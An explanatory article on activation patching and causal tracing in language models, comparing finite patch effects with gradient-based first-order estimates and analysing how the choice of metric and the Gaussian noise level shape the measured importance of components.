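# Finite and infinitesimal interventions in activation patching: how the size of a change affects the causal effect measured in a neural network

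## What it means to intervene on an activation

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network, overwrites one of its intermediate vectors, lets the rest of the computation proceed and measures how much the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. Researchers also use the names causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, sometimes for the whole method and sometimes for one variant. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to individual neurons and attention heads in language models and found that the effects behind gender bias were concentrated in a small part of the network.

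An intervention overwrites an activation, and the change can be large or tiny. A large change replaces the whole vector with one from another input, while a tiny change nudges the vector to measure the rate at which the network's output changes. The two measurements often agree up to a scale factor, but they can also disagree about how much a component matters, and even about whether it helps or hurts.

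### The transformer as a grid

Most patching experiments on language models use transformers, the architecture behind current chat assistants. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network maps each token to a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The resulting states can be pictured as a grid, with token positions down the side and layers across the top. Each cell holds the vector for one position at one layer. An activation is any such vector, or any single number the network computes for a given input.

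Each layer adds to the state it receives. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the state at position i after layer l is

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the contribution of the attention heads and m that of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. So the state at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own, and information in it persists unless a later layer cancels it.

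Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a score for each pair of positions and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds a weighted mix of information from the source positions to the stream at the destination. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (each entry is a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that attention usually routes information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

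After the last layer, a matrix converts the state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one term and leave the others alone. But the softmax in each head, the activation function in each MLP and the normalisation before each layer are nonlinear, so doubling a change to an activation may not double the change in the output.

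### Setting a value instead of reading one

The standard tool for finding patterns in recorded activations is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the network may not use it.

A probe can also succeed when the representation does not contain the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained a probe to predict a concept's label from a representation that did not contain the concept. When the label was uncorrelated with the feature that the representation did contain, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 50%. Accuracy rose with the correlation because the probe was using the other feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025)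 therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and using causal interventions to confirm them.

An intervention replaces the activation that the earlier layers computed with a chosen value, then lets the later computation run. Meng and colleagues treat the grid of states as a causal graph, in which each cell depends on cells in earlier layers at the same or earlier positions. Overwriting one cell can therefore affect only cells in later layers, at the same or later positions. If the output changes, the overwritten activation caused the change, because nothing else differed between the runs with and without the intervention.

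Reading a vector and intervening with it can give noticeably different impressions of it. PatchLens, a browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues built for non-experts, offers both methods. To read a state from the middle of the network, it applies the final vocabulary matrix and shows which tokens the state is closest to. In their demonstration, the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" is closest to "France", with "Paris" only third. But copying that state into the same layer of "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the prediction from Rome to Paris.

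### Three runs on two landmarks

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with two prompts. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should continue with "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", which should continue with "Rome". In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the MLP output at layer 15 on the last token of the landmark's name, with the stored activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If "Paris" becomes much more likely than in the corrupted run, the stored activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

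The researcher then repeats the patched run for every layer, head and position of interest, and usually shows the effects in a heatmap or line plot. Each entry requires a forward pass, so people working on large models often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

The components that the experiment can find depend on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* by overwriting activations from the Colosseum prompt. Activations from "The Louvre is in" locate the parts of the network that handle the landmark, and activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locate where the network stores the language of the prompt. A pair of prompts ending "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the parts that select which attribute to recall. A component that behaves identically on both prompts will show no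 effect, however much the network relies on it. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

A less obvious problem is that the patched run combines an Eiffel Tower activation with a context in which every other activation came from the Colosseum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context.

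### Restoring and breaking

Researchers can also use the same pair of prompts in the other direction, by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run and looking for damage. This is usually called noising, and inserting a clean activation into the corrupted run to look for recovery is called denoising, though neither needs to involve random noise. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs it.

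Restoring an activation in a corrupted run and corrupting the same activation in a clean run can have different effects. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron at that position raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the head's output in the corrupted run does not bring back the completion, because "Peace" is still missing, but corrupting that output in the clean run breaks the completion. The results are reversed if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone. Restoring one head then brings the behaviour back, while corrupting one does no harm because the other still produces it.

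The difference between the effect of restoring an activation and the effect of corrupting it also depends on the size of the corruption. Suppose a toy network's output is the product of two activations, A and B, both equal to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, while corrupting A alone in the clean run lowers it from 1 to 0. If the corruption is weaker and both activations fall only to 0.5, restoring A raises the output from 0.25 to 0.5, an effect of 0.25, and corrupting A lowers it from 1 to 0.5, an effect of 0.5. Halving the corruption therefore reduces the difference between the two effects from 1 to 0.25.

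*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for transformers. The gap between the two measurements is at most the product of three factors: how far the corruption moves the patched component, how far it moves everything that bypasses that component, and how sharply the later layers curve. If the later layers simply add the two changes, the gap is zero however large the changes are.

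In real models, the gap ranges from negligible to severe. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each method and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means an identical order. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. It fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on indirect object identification, where the corruption made a larger change by replacing all the names. In this task, the network reads something like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". We can learn very little from a ranking of components in the second experiment unless we also know the direction of the patch.

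### The number at the end

Every effect is a difference in some metric, a single number that the researcher reads from the output. Three are common.

The first metric is the probability of the correct answer, here P(Paris). The effect of a patch is P(Paris) in the patched run minus P(Paris) in the corrupted run.

The logit difference is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda divide the change in this difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally does not change the logit difference.

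KL divergence compares the entire output distribution with that of the clean run. It is the sum, over all tokens in the vocabulary, of the clean probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the clean probability and the new one. It is 0 when the distributions match. The effect of a patch is how much it reduces the divergence.

These metrics can give different results for the same patch, partly because of how they are calculated. Suppose Paris and Rome are the only possible answers, so the probability of Paris is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit difference. Suppose also that the network responds linearly, with each equal step of the patch adding 2 to d.

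| Logit difference, Paris minus Rome | Probability of Paris | Gain from the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.016 |

This is a straight line in logits, but the softmax at the output makes it look like a threshold followed by a plateau in probability. Someone who plotted only the last column could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network contains a switch.

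The same arithmetic affects comparisons between prompts. Adding 2 to the logit difference raises a probability of 0.5 by 38 percentage points, but it raises a probability of 0.99 by less than one point, to about 0.9986. The component therefore looks about 44 times more important on the first prompt. For a very small step, the ratio is about 25, because the slope of the curve, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at the first starting point and 0.0099 at the second. So even in this toy case, with a perfectly proportional network, how much more the component matters on one prompt than the other depends on the size of the step.

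This also happens in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda plot the results of a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference appears as a jump in probability, and beyond layer 18 the probability flattens out.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the John and Mary task, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In the corrupted run the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the cut-off for detection was −0.027. Head 11.10, which earlier work had identified as harming performance, scored −0.022 and so was not detected. Zhang and Nanda did detect it using logit difference, which has no such floor.

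Logit difference is the best default of the three, and both guides favour it, but it can mislead. In the corrupted run, "Rome" has a much higher logit than "Paris". A patch that only disrupts the computation will bring the logits of all tokens closer together, which raises the logit difference without adding any information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. Logit difference avoids the nonlinearity of the final softmax, but the effect of a patch at layer 5 is still nonlinear because the activation has to pass through every head and MLP above it.

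### How far to move

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) write the effect of a patch as M(a + δ) − M(a). Here a is the activation's current value, δ is the replacement value minus a, and M is the metric as a function of that one activation, with the rest of the context fixed.

That formula does not fix the length of δ. Swapping the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower and adding heavy Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, another common way to corrupt a prompt, generally produce changes of different lengths and in different directions. A researcher can also apply half of δ, or a thousandth of it, and scale up the measured effect. If M changed linearly along δ, these smaller changes would give the same result as the full patch. Since M is usually nonlinear, the researcher has to choose how far to move the activation, and the measured importance of a component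 can depend on that choice.

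## Deciding which effect to measure: a difference between two states or a rate of change at one

Suppose the researcher has chosen a replacement value, which settles the patch direction δ. Instead of applying all of δ at once, they can add a fraction t of it and record the metric for every t between 0 and 1. The result is the response curve:

g(t) = M(a + tδ)

At t = 0 the activation has its present value, and at t = 1 it has the replacement value.

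The finite effect is the total change along this curve, g(1) − g(0). The first-order effect is the curve's slope at its starting point, g′(0). By the chain rule, this slope equals ∇M(a) · δ, where the gradient ∇M(a) lists the rate at which the metric changes with each entry of the activation. The dot product multiplies each rate by the matching entry of δ and adds up the results. Because t runs from 0 to 1, g′(0) is also the change that the full patch would produce if the curve kept its initial slope. Both effects are therefore in units of the metric, and we can compare them directly.

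### A saturated attention weight

Suppose an attention head can attend to only two positions, the first of which is the landmark's name, and that full attention to the name adds 10 to the logit difference. The softmax depends only on the difference s between the two scores, and the weight on the name is p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so the metric is 10p. On the clean prompt, s is 6 and the name receives 99.8% of the attention. On the other prompt, s is −2, which would reduce that share to 11.9%. The patch direction is therefore a single number, −2 − 6 = −8.

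| Fraction of the patch, t | Score, s | Metric, 10p | Slope of the response curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9.975 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 9.820 | −1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.808 | −8.40 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 5.000 | −20.00 |
| 1 | −2 | 1.192 | −8.40 |

The finite effect is −8.78, but the first-order effect is −0.20, more than 40 times smaller. At s = 6 the softmax is saturated: p is so close to 1 that a small change in the score makes almost no difference. About 87% of the fall comes in the second half of the patch, and the slope at the start contains almost no trace of it. (Correcting for the curvature at s = 6 only moves the estimate to −0.98.)

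Patching in the reverse direction, from −2 to 6, gives a finite effect of +8.78, the same number as before with the opposite sign. The slope at s = −2 gives a first-order effect of +8.40, which is 4% too small. The network, the two scores and the path between them are the same, so the starting point is the only reason this estimate is good and the earlier one was useless.

The metric is not nearly linear from −2, even though the first-order effect is close to the finite effect over the full distance. If we patch only a quarter as far, from −2 to 0, the finite effect is 3.81 and the first-order effect is 2.10, an error of 45%. The good match over the full distance is a coincidence, because the underestimate from the steep stretch around s = 0 nearly cancels the overestimate from the flat stretch above s = 4. A first-order effect can also be larger than any possible change in the metric. Starting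 from s = 0, a patch of −8 has a first-order effect of −20, but the metric starts at 5 and cannot fall below 0.

### The finite effect as an average slope

There is an exact relation between the slopes and the finite effect. Cut the patch into many short steps. Over each step the curve is nearly straight, so the metric changes by about the local slope times the length of the step. Adding up the steps gives the finite effect, and the sum becomes exact as the steps shrink:

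M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to g. Since the interval has length 1, the integral is the average slope of the response curve. Even a crude average is close to the true value of −8.78 in the attention example. The slopes at s = 5, 3, 1 and −1 are −0.53, −3.61, −15.73 and −15.73, and their mean is −8.90.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays flat, for a total change of 1. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives this change correctly. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so a gradient taken there assigns x no importance. Using the slope at x = 0 gives a change of 2, twice the actual change.

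Subtracting the first-order effect from the finite effect leaves

∫₀¹ [g′(t) − g′(0)] dt

which is the average amount by which the slope departs from its initial value. On a straight response curve this is zero for a patch of any length. On a bent curve it is zero only if the departures cancel.

Sundararajan and colleagues built an attribution method, integrated gradients, on this identity. It divides the finite effect among the entries of a vector. Entry i receives

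δᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂aᵢ (a + tδ) dt

and the shares add up exactly to the finite effect, a property called completeness. They applied it to inputs, moving from a neutral baseline such as a black image to the image that the network had classified.

The same calculation works inside the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use a hidden vector's value on another prompt as the baseline. Subtracting the sum of the shares from the unpatched output then gives exactly the output that activation patching would produce. They add that this is an inefficient way to run a patch. Overwriting the vector takes one forward pass but doesn't give the shares, while integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

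The shares can also depend on the path taken between the two endpoints, although completeness holds for any path, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes. For example, suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂) and the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller, so it receives the whole change of 1. If x₁ moves first and x₂ second, the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ starts to move, so x₂ receives the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The finite effect depends only on the endpoints, so this dispute does not affect it.

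### When the slope has the wrong sign

In the attention example, the first-order effect is far too small but has the right sign, because more attention to the landmark always raises the metric. Adding a weak second route from the score to the metric can make the sign wrong too. Suppose this route lowers the metric by 0.1 per unit of s, so that the metric is 10p − 0.1s. Patching from 6 to −2 now changes the metric by −7.98. But at s = 6 the softmax is saturated and contributes little to the slope, so the second route determines the slope's sign, and the first-order effect is +0.60. Anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the clean score counts against the right answer.

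Rankings can go wrong in the same way. Suppose we use the original metric to compare the attention score with a neuron whose patch lowers that metric by exactly 1 along a straight response curve. The attention score's finite effect is almost nine times as large as the neuron's, but its first-order effect is only a fifth as large.

How often this happens depends on the network. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set random groups of input features to zero and checked whether the attributions that several methods gave those features added up to the change in the output. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results, because the network behaved almost linearly. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were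 poor at predicting the sign of the change.

Integrated gradients was among the methods that failed on Inception V3, so averaging slopes is not enough by itself. The identity gives the effect of a patch only if the path runs from the unpatched state to the patched one. Integrated gradients changed all the pixels together, whereas the test changed only some of them. These experiments changed inputs rather than internal activations, but the mathematics is the same.

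### Two kinds of causal statement

The finite effect is the difference between two states. If the score had been −2 instead of 6, with the rest of the context unchanged, the logit difference would have been 8.78 lower. The slope measures local sensitivity. Near s = 6, raising the score by a small amount h raises the logit difference by about 0.025h. Both results are true of the same network, but it is an error to multiply 0.025 by −8 and treat the product, −0.2, as the finite effect.

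The difference and the slope both describe the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues call overwriting a value a hard intervention, so setting the score to 6.001 is a hard intervention, as is setting it to −2. The slope is the limit of the resulting difference divided by the size of the change, as that size shrinks to zero. It is therefore a causal measure, unlike the correlations that a probe finds.

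Interpretability researchers often reserve the word "causal" for the finite effect. Zhang and Wang, for example, describe activation patching as measuring "the true causal effect of this substitution" and treat the gradient as an approximation to it. This usage has a philosophical tradition behind it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects patching with David Lewis's counterfactual theory, under which an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause but not without it.

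An activation, however, always has some value, so researchers have to decide what counts as its absence. Mueller lists several values that researchers use: the value from a minimally different prompt, the value from an unrelated one, the average over ordinary text, and zero, which Mueller says people generally consider unprincipled. In the attention example, replacing 6 with 4 lowers the metric by 0.16, replacing it with 0 lowers it by 4.98, and replacing it with −2 lowers it by 8.78. Each number is the true effect of its own substitution, and nothing in the network makes any one of them the single effect of the score.

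Mueller also defines a counterfactual activation as any value that a component would not take for a given input without intervention. Even a shift of one thousandth of δ meets this definition. So the counterfactual theory explains why patching is causal, but not why a patch has to be large.

A finite contrast can also miss a dependence. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments*, draw a dose-response curve, which plots the average outcome against the dose of a treatment, that is symmetric about a dose of 3.5. Two doses equally far from 3.5 on either side give the same outcome, so the contrast between them is zero, even though the outcome is rising at the lower dose and falling at the higher one. If the response curve of a patch had this shape, swapping between two such activations would have zero effect. That result would be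 correct for the swap, but a researcher might wrongly conclude from it that the output does not depend on the activation, and rule out the component.

Zhang and Wang's phrase is accurate, then, as long as "of this substitution" stays in it.

### Does a slope avoid the arbitrary choice?

Statisticians who study continuous treatments, such as doses or tax rates, have argued for the derivative. In *Incremental Causal Effects*, Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019) shift everyone's treatment from its present level by the same very small amount, then divide the average change in the outcome by that amount. They contrast this incremental effect with the average treatment effect, which compares outcomes when the whole population is at one level with outcomes when it is at another. A government considering a slight tax rise needs the incremental effect. The review *Incremental causal effects* (2021) uses the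 same term for the effect of shifting the odds of receiving a yes-or-no treatment by an amount the researcher chooses, which is a finite change.

*Optimally weighted average derivative effects* (2023) gives a reason to let the shift shrink to zero. At an exploratory stage, researchers may have no particular intervention in mind, and large shifts may be unrealistic for some people. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly notes that local perturbations need no reference value when explaining classifiers, although it says that switching a feature off entirely answers the more natural question. A researcher screening thousands of attention heads is in much the same exploratory position, so the argument is worth considering there too.

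But much of the statistical case for measuring a rate of change depends on having only observational data. Doctors seldom give a low dose to patients with severe symptoms, so medical records contain little evidence about what a low dose would do for them. Patients on very different doses may also differ in unrecorded ways. Rothenhäusler and Yu prove that if people on similar treatments are comparable in the right way, the data determine the incremental effect but generally not the average treatment effect. They also show that estimates of the incremental effect often have a smaller sampling error.

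Neither advantage carries over to patching on a given prompt, because the researcher can set the score to −2, run the network and read the answer, which will be the same every time. The worry about realism still applies, because a replacement value may not fit its new context, while a tiny shift stays close to a state that the network reached.

Calculating a first-order effect requires a replacement value, even though calculating the gradient does not. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes a similar distinction for inputs. A gradient measures sensitivity, and to estimate a change in the output, one has to multiply the gradient by the input or by the input's difference from a baseline.

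The choice between the two measures matters even when the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues consider an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. By the slopes, the second investment matters nearly ten times as much, which is the right comparison for deciding where to put the next dollar. Compared with having invested nothing, however, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. The ranking reverses because each contribution depends on the amount invested as well as the slope.

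The two slopes can at least be compared in dollars, but activations have no common unit. If we multiply an activation by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but the gradient with respect to that activation becomes a tenth of what it was. A ranking of components by raw gradients therefore depends partly on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying the gradient by δ fixes this, because δ is now ten times longer, but computing δ requires a replacement value, which using the slope alone was supposed to avoid.

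The researcher also has to choose where to take the slope. The metric changes by 0.025 per unit of score at s = 6 and by 1.05 at s = −2, about 43 times as much. Whether the researcher starts from the clean run or the corrupted run can matter as much as what they patch in.

The question should determine which effect to measure. "This head's attention to the landmark is why the model answers Paris rather than Rome" is a claim about two states, so the evidence for it should be the finite effect between them. A first-order effect takes little compute to estimate that finite effect, but the estimate can be wrong. Ancona and colleagues' example of a use for local attributions is finding which tiny change to an image would most disturb a classifier. For that question, the slope is the right quantity to measure, and a large patch could easily give the wrong answer.

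If the research question does not determine which effect to measure, a researcher can report the whole response curve. *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (Zhang, Chen and Giessing, 2024) treats the entire dose-response curve as the causal effect of a continuous treatment. One of its applications is air pollution, where people in the same place tend to experience only one level of exposure. The method therefore estimates slopes near the exposures that occurred and integrates them to recover the curve, using the same identity that underlies integrated gradients. A researcher studying a neural network does not need to estimate slopes first, because the response curve can be measured directly with one forward pass per value of t. In the attention example, the five passes in the table are enough to show the saturation.

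## Running causal tracing with Gaussian noise and setting the noise level

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that uses random noise to corrupt the input. A researcher adds noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject, which usually stops the model from giving its original answer, and then restores clean activations one at a time to find which ones bring the answer back. The noise level the researcher chooses determines how far each activation moves from its clean value, and therefore the length of δ for every patch.

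### From mediation analysis to added noise

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect by the route it takes. A training course might raise wages partly by making people better at the job and partly by giving them a certificate, which is then a mediator. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Judea Pearl defined the indirect effect using a counterfactual. In this example, it is the change in wages if people didn't take the course but each had the certificate status they would have had with it. This is very hard to arrange with people, because each person either takes the course or doesn't. But a researcher can run a neural network both ways and copy the mediator's value from one run to the other.

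Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020. Their treatment was a swapped word, such as "man" in place of "nurse" in "The nurse said that". In 2022, Meng and colleagues kept the framework but added Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings instead of swapping words. The mediator is one internal state, and the outcome is the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect is how much that probability rises, relative to the noisy run, when the state is restored to its clean value.

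### The procedure

GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes the example prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The experiment has five steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the state at every position and layer. Call the probability of "Seattle" P.
2. Add an independent Gaussian random number to every entry of the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Call the new probability P\*.
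3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite one state, such as the one at the last subject token after layer 15, with its stored clean value. The later layers then run normally, although the noise still reaches them through other positions. Call the result P(restored).
4. Do the same for every position and layer, with ten different draws of the noise.
5. Repeat the whole experiment on 1,000 facts and average the results.

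The total effect is P − P\*, and the indirect effect of a state is P(restored) − P\*. Meng and colleagues also measured the direct effect, which bypasses the chosen state, but found it noisy and uninformative.

They used only facts that GPT-2 XL knew. They let the model continue each prompt and kept the cases where it named the correct object before any other capitalised word.

Overwriting a state restores the contributions of all earlier layers, but restoring the contribution of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. For MLP and attention layers, Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at one position, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. A peak "at layer 17" in their MLP plot therefore comes from restoring layers 13 to 22.

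The tutorial *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023) re-implements the method and prints the model's predictions for the Space Needle prompt. A single draw of noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 97.6% to 2.6%. The other leading candidates also began the names of large North American cities, including "Los", "San", "Toronto" and "Chicago", each at about 3%. So the noise removed the information about which landmark it was, but the model could still predict a city from the rest of the prompt.

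### Three standard deviations, or a variance of three standard deviations?

Meng and colleagues write the noise as N(0; ν) with ν = 3σₜ, where σₜ is the standard deviation of the token embeddings. In this notation, ν would usually be the variance, which would make the noise much stronger. Arora's code multiplies standard normal numbers by 0.1346, which the tutorial describes as three times the standard deviation, so σₜ is about 0.045. If 0.1346 were the variance, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.37, about eight times σₜ.

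They almost certainly meant the standard deviation. A variance has the units of a squared embedding, so setting it to three times a standard deviation would make the relative strength of the noise depend on the scale of the embeddings. Later papers write the formula unambiguously. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) uses N(0, (3σ)²), and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) uses N(0, ν²) with ν = 3σ.

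Even on this reading, the noise is a large intervention. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 entries, so the noise added to each token is a vector about 0.1346 × √1600 ≈ 5.4 long, while a typical embedding is only about 1.8 from the average embedding. The right absolute noise level also varies between models. Meng and colleagues used 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX to match the magnitudes of those models' embeddings.

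### What the noise showed in GPT-2 XL

On the 1,000 facts, the average probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points, slightly more than the difference between these two figures because they are rounded. The table compares the largest average indirect effects with that total.

| What was restored | Position | Peak layer | Average indirect effect, points | Share of the total effect |
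|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP layers | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention layers | Last subject token | – | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention layers | Last token of the prompt | 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

Strong effects at the end of the prompt were expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was a strong effect at an early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single vector there undid almost half of the noise's effect on the prediction, even though the subject's embeddings were still corrupted.

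One number in the paper's appendix conflicts with this. It gives the average probability after restoring the state at about layer 15 as 15.0%, which would make the indirect effect 6.5 points. An effect of 8.7 points requires about 17.2%. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the MLP layers, where it fits the reported effect, so the figure for the state may be a copying error.

Meng and colleagues tested whether the MLPs were responsible for the early site by restoring a state while freezing that position's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such change. This is better evidence for the MLPs' role than the table alone, because it shows that an early clean state can't bring back the answer without the later MLPs.

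Averaging also hides facts that follow a different pattern. For the fact about where Mitsubishi Electric is located, the important state is at "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" has little effect.

### Weaker noise and other shapes of noise

Meng and colleagues varied the corruption to check whether the results depended on it. Corrupting one more token after the subject reduced the effects somewhat but left the pattern in place. Lowering the standard deviation of the noise from 3σₜ to σₜ, however, made the average total effect very small, which left so little damage to repair that the indirect effects were difficult to see.

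Two other kinds of noise produced smaller total effects than the standard setting, but the effects were still large enough for tracing. One was uniform noise between −3σₜ and 3σₜ, which has a standard deviation of only 1.73σₜ, so it differs from the standard noise in size as well as shape. We would expect the smaller size alone to reduce the effect.

The other was Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. This noise has about the same total variance as the independent noise at σₜ that had failed, so the strength of the noise can't be the whole explanation. The matched noise is concentrated in directions along which real embeddings vary, and the model is presumably more sensitive to those. It also has a non-zero mean, which adds the same shift to every draw. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, but the derivation below shows why a non-zero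 mean could matter a lot.

### Why small noise has such a small average effect

Let e be the subject's clean embeddings, and let z contain one independent standard normal number for each entry of e. Noise of strength σ then changes the embeddings to e + σz. For small σ, the metric is approximately

M(e + σz) ≈ M(e) + σ g·z + ½σ² zᵀHz

where g is the gradient of the metric and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The Hessian describes how the slopes change as the embeddings move.

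Now average over many draws. The first-order term disappears, because each entry of z is as likely to be positive as negative. In the second-order term, the product of two different entries of z also averages to zero, while the square of each entry averages to 1. Only the diagonal of H survives, and the sum of its diagonal entries is the trace:

mean change ≈ ½σ² tr(H)

The average total effect has the same size and the opposite sign, because it subtracts the corrupted value from the clean one. If the metric were a linear function of the embeddings, the average total effect would be zero at every noise level, even though a single draw could change the output a lot. Zero-mean noise therefore changes the average metric only because the network is nonlinear. Noise with a nonzero mean μ adds a term g·μ that does not average to zero, which is how the covariance-matched noise could have a larger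 effect at the same variance.

Individual draws are much less well behaved than their average. Their scatter comes mainly from the first-order term and has a standard deviation of about σ|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. When σ shrinks by a factor of ten, the scatter shrinks by ten but the mean effect shrinks by a hundred. To bring the standard error of the average down to 1/k of the mean effect, a researcher needs about

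n ≈ 4k²|g|² / (σ² tr(H)²)

draws. The number grows as 1/σ².

For example, suppose there is only one embedding entry, and adding noise ε to it makes the metric 0.6 + 0.5ε − ε². The mean change in the metric is then exactly −σ². The last column gives the number of draws needed to make the standard error a fifth of the size of the mean change.

| Noise level σ | Mean change | Scatter between draws | Draws needed |
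|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.197 | 120 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.052 | 675 |
| 0.03 | −0.0009 | 0.015 | 7,000 |
| 0.01 | −0.0001 | 0.005 | 62,600 |

Ten draws on one prompt would be far too few here. Meng and colleagues average over 10,000 draws, ten for each fact, and averaging over facts also helps to cancel the first-order terms. This averaging would be enough for the third row of the table but not for the fourth.

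If the quadratic rule held up to 3σₜ, lowering the noise to σₜ would divide both effects by nine. The total effect would fall from 18.6 points to about 2, and the indirect effect at layer 15 from 8.7 points to about 1. Noise of 3σₜ is probably too strong for the approximation, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Meng and colleagues measured at σₜ.

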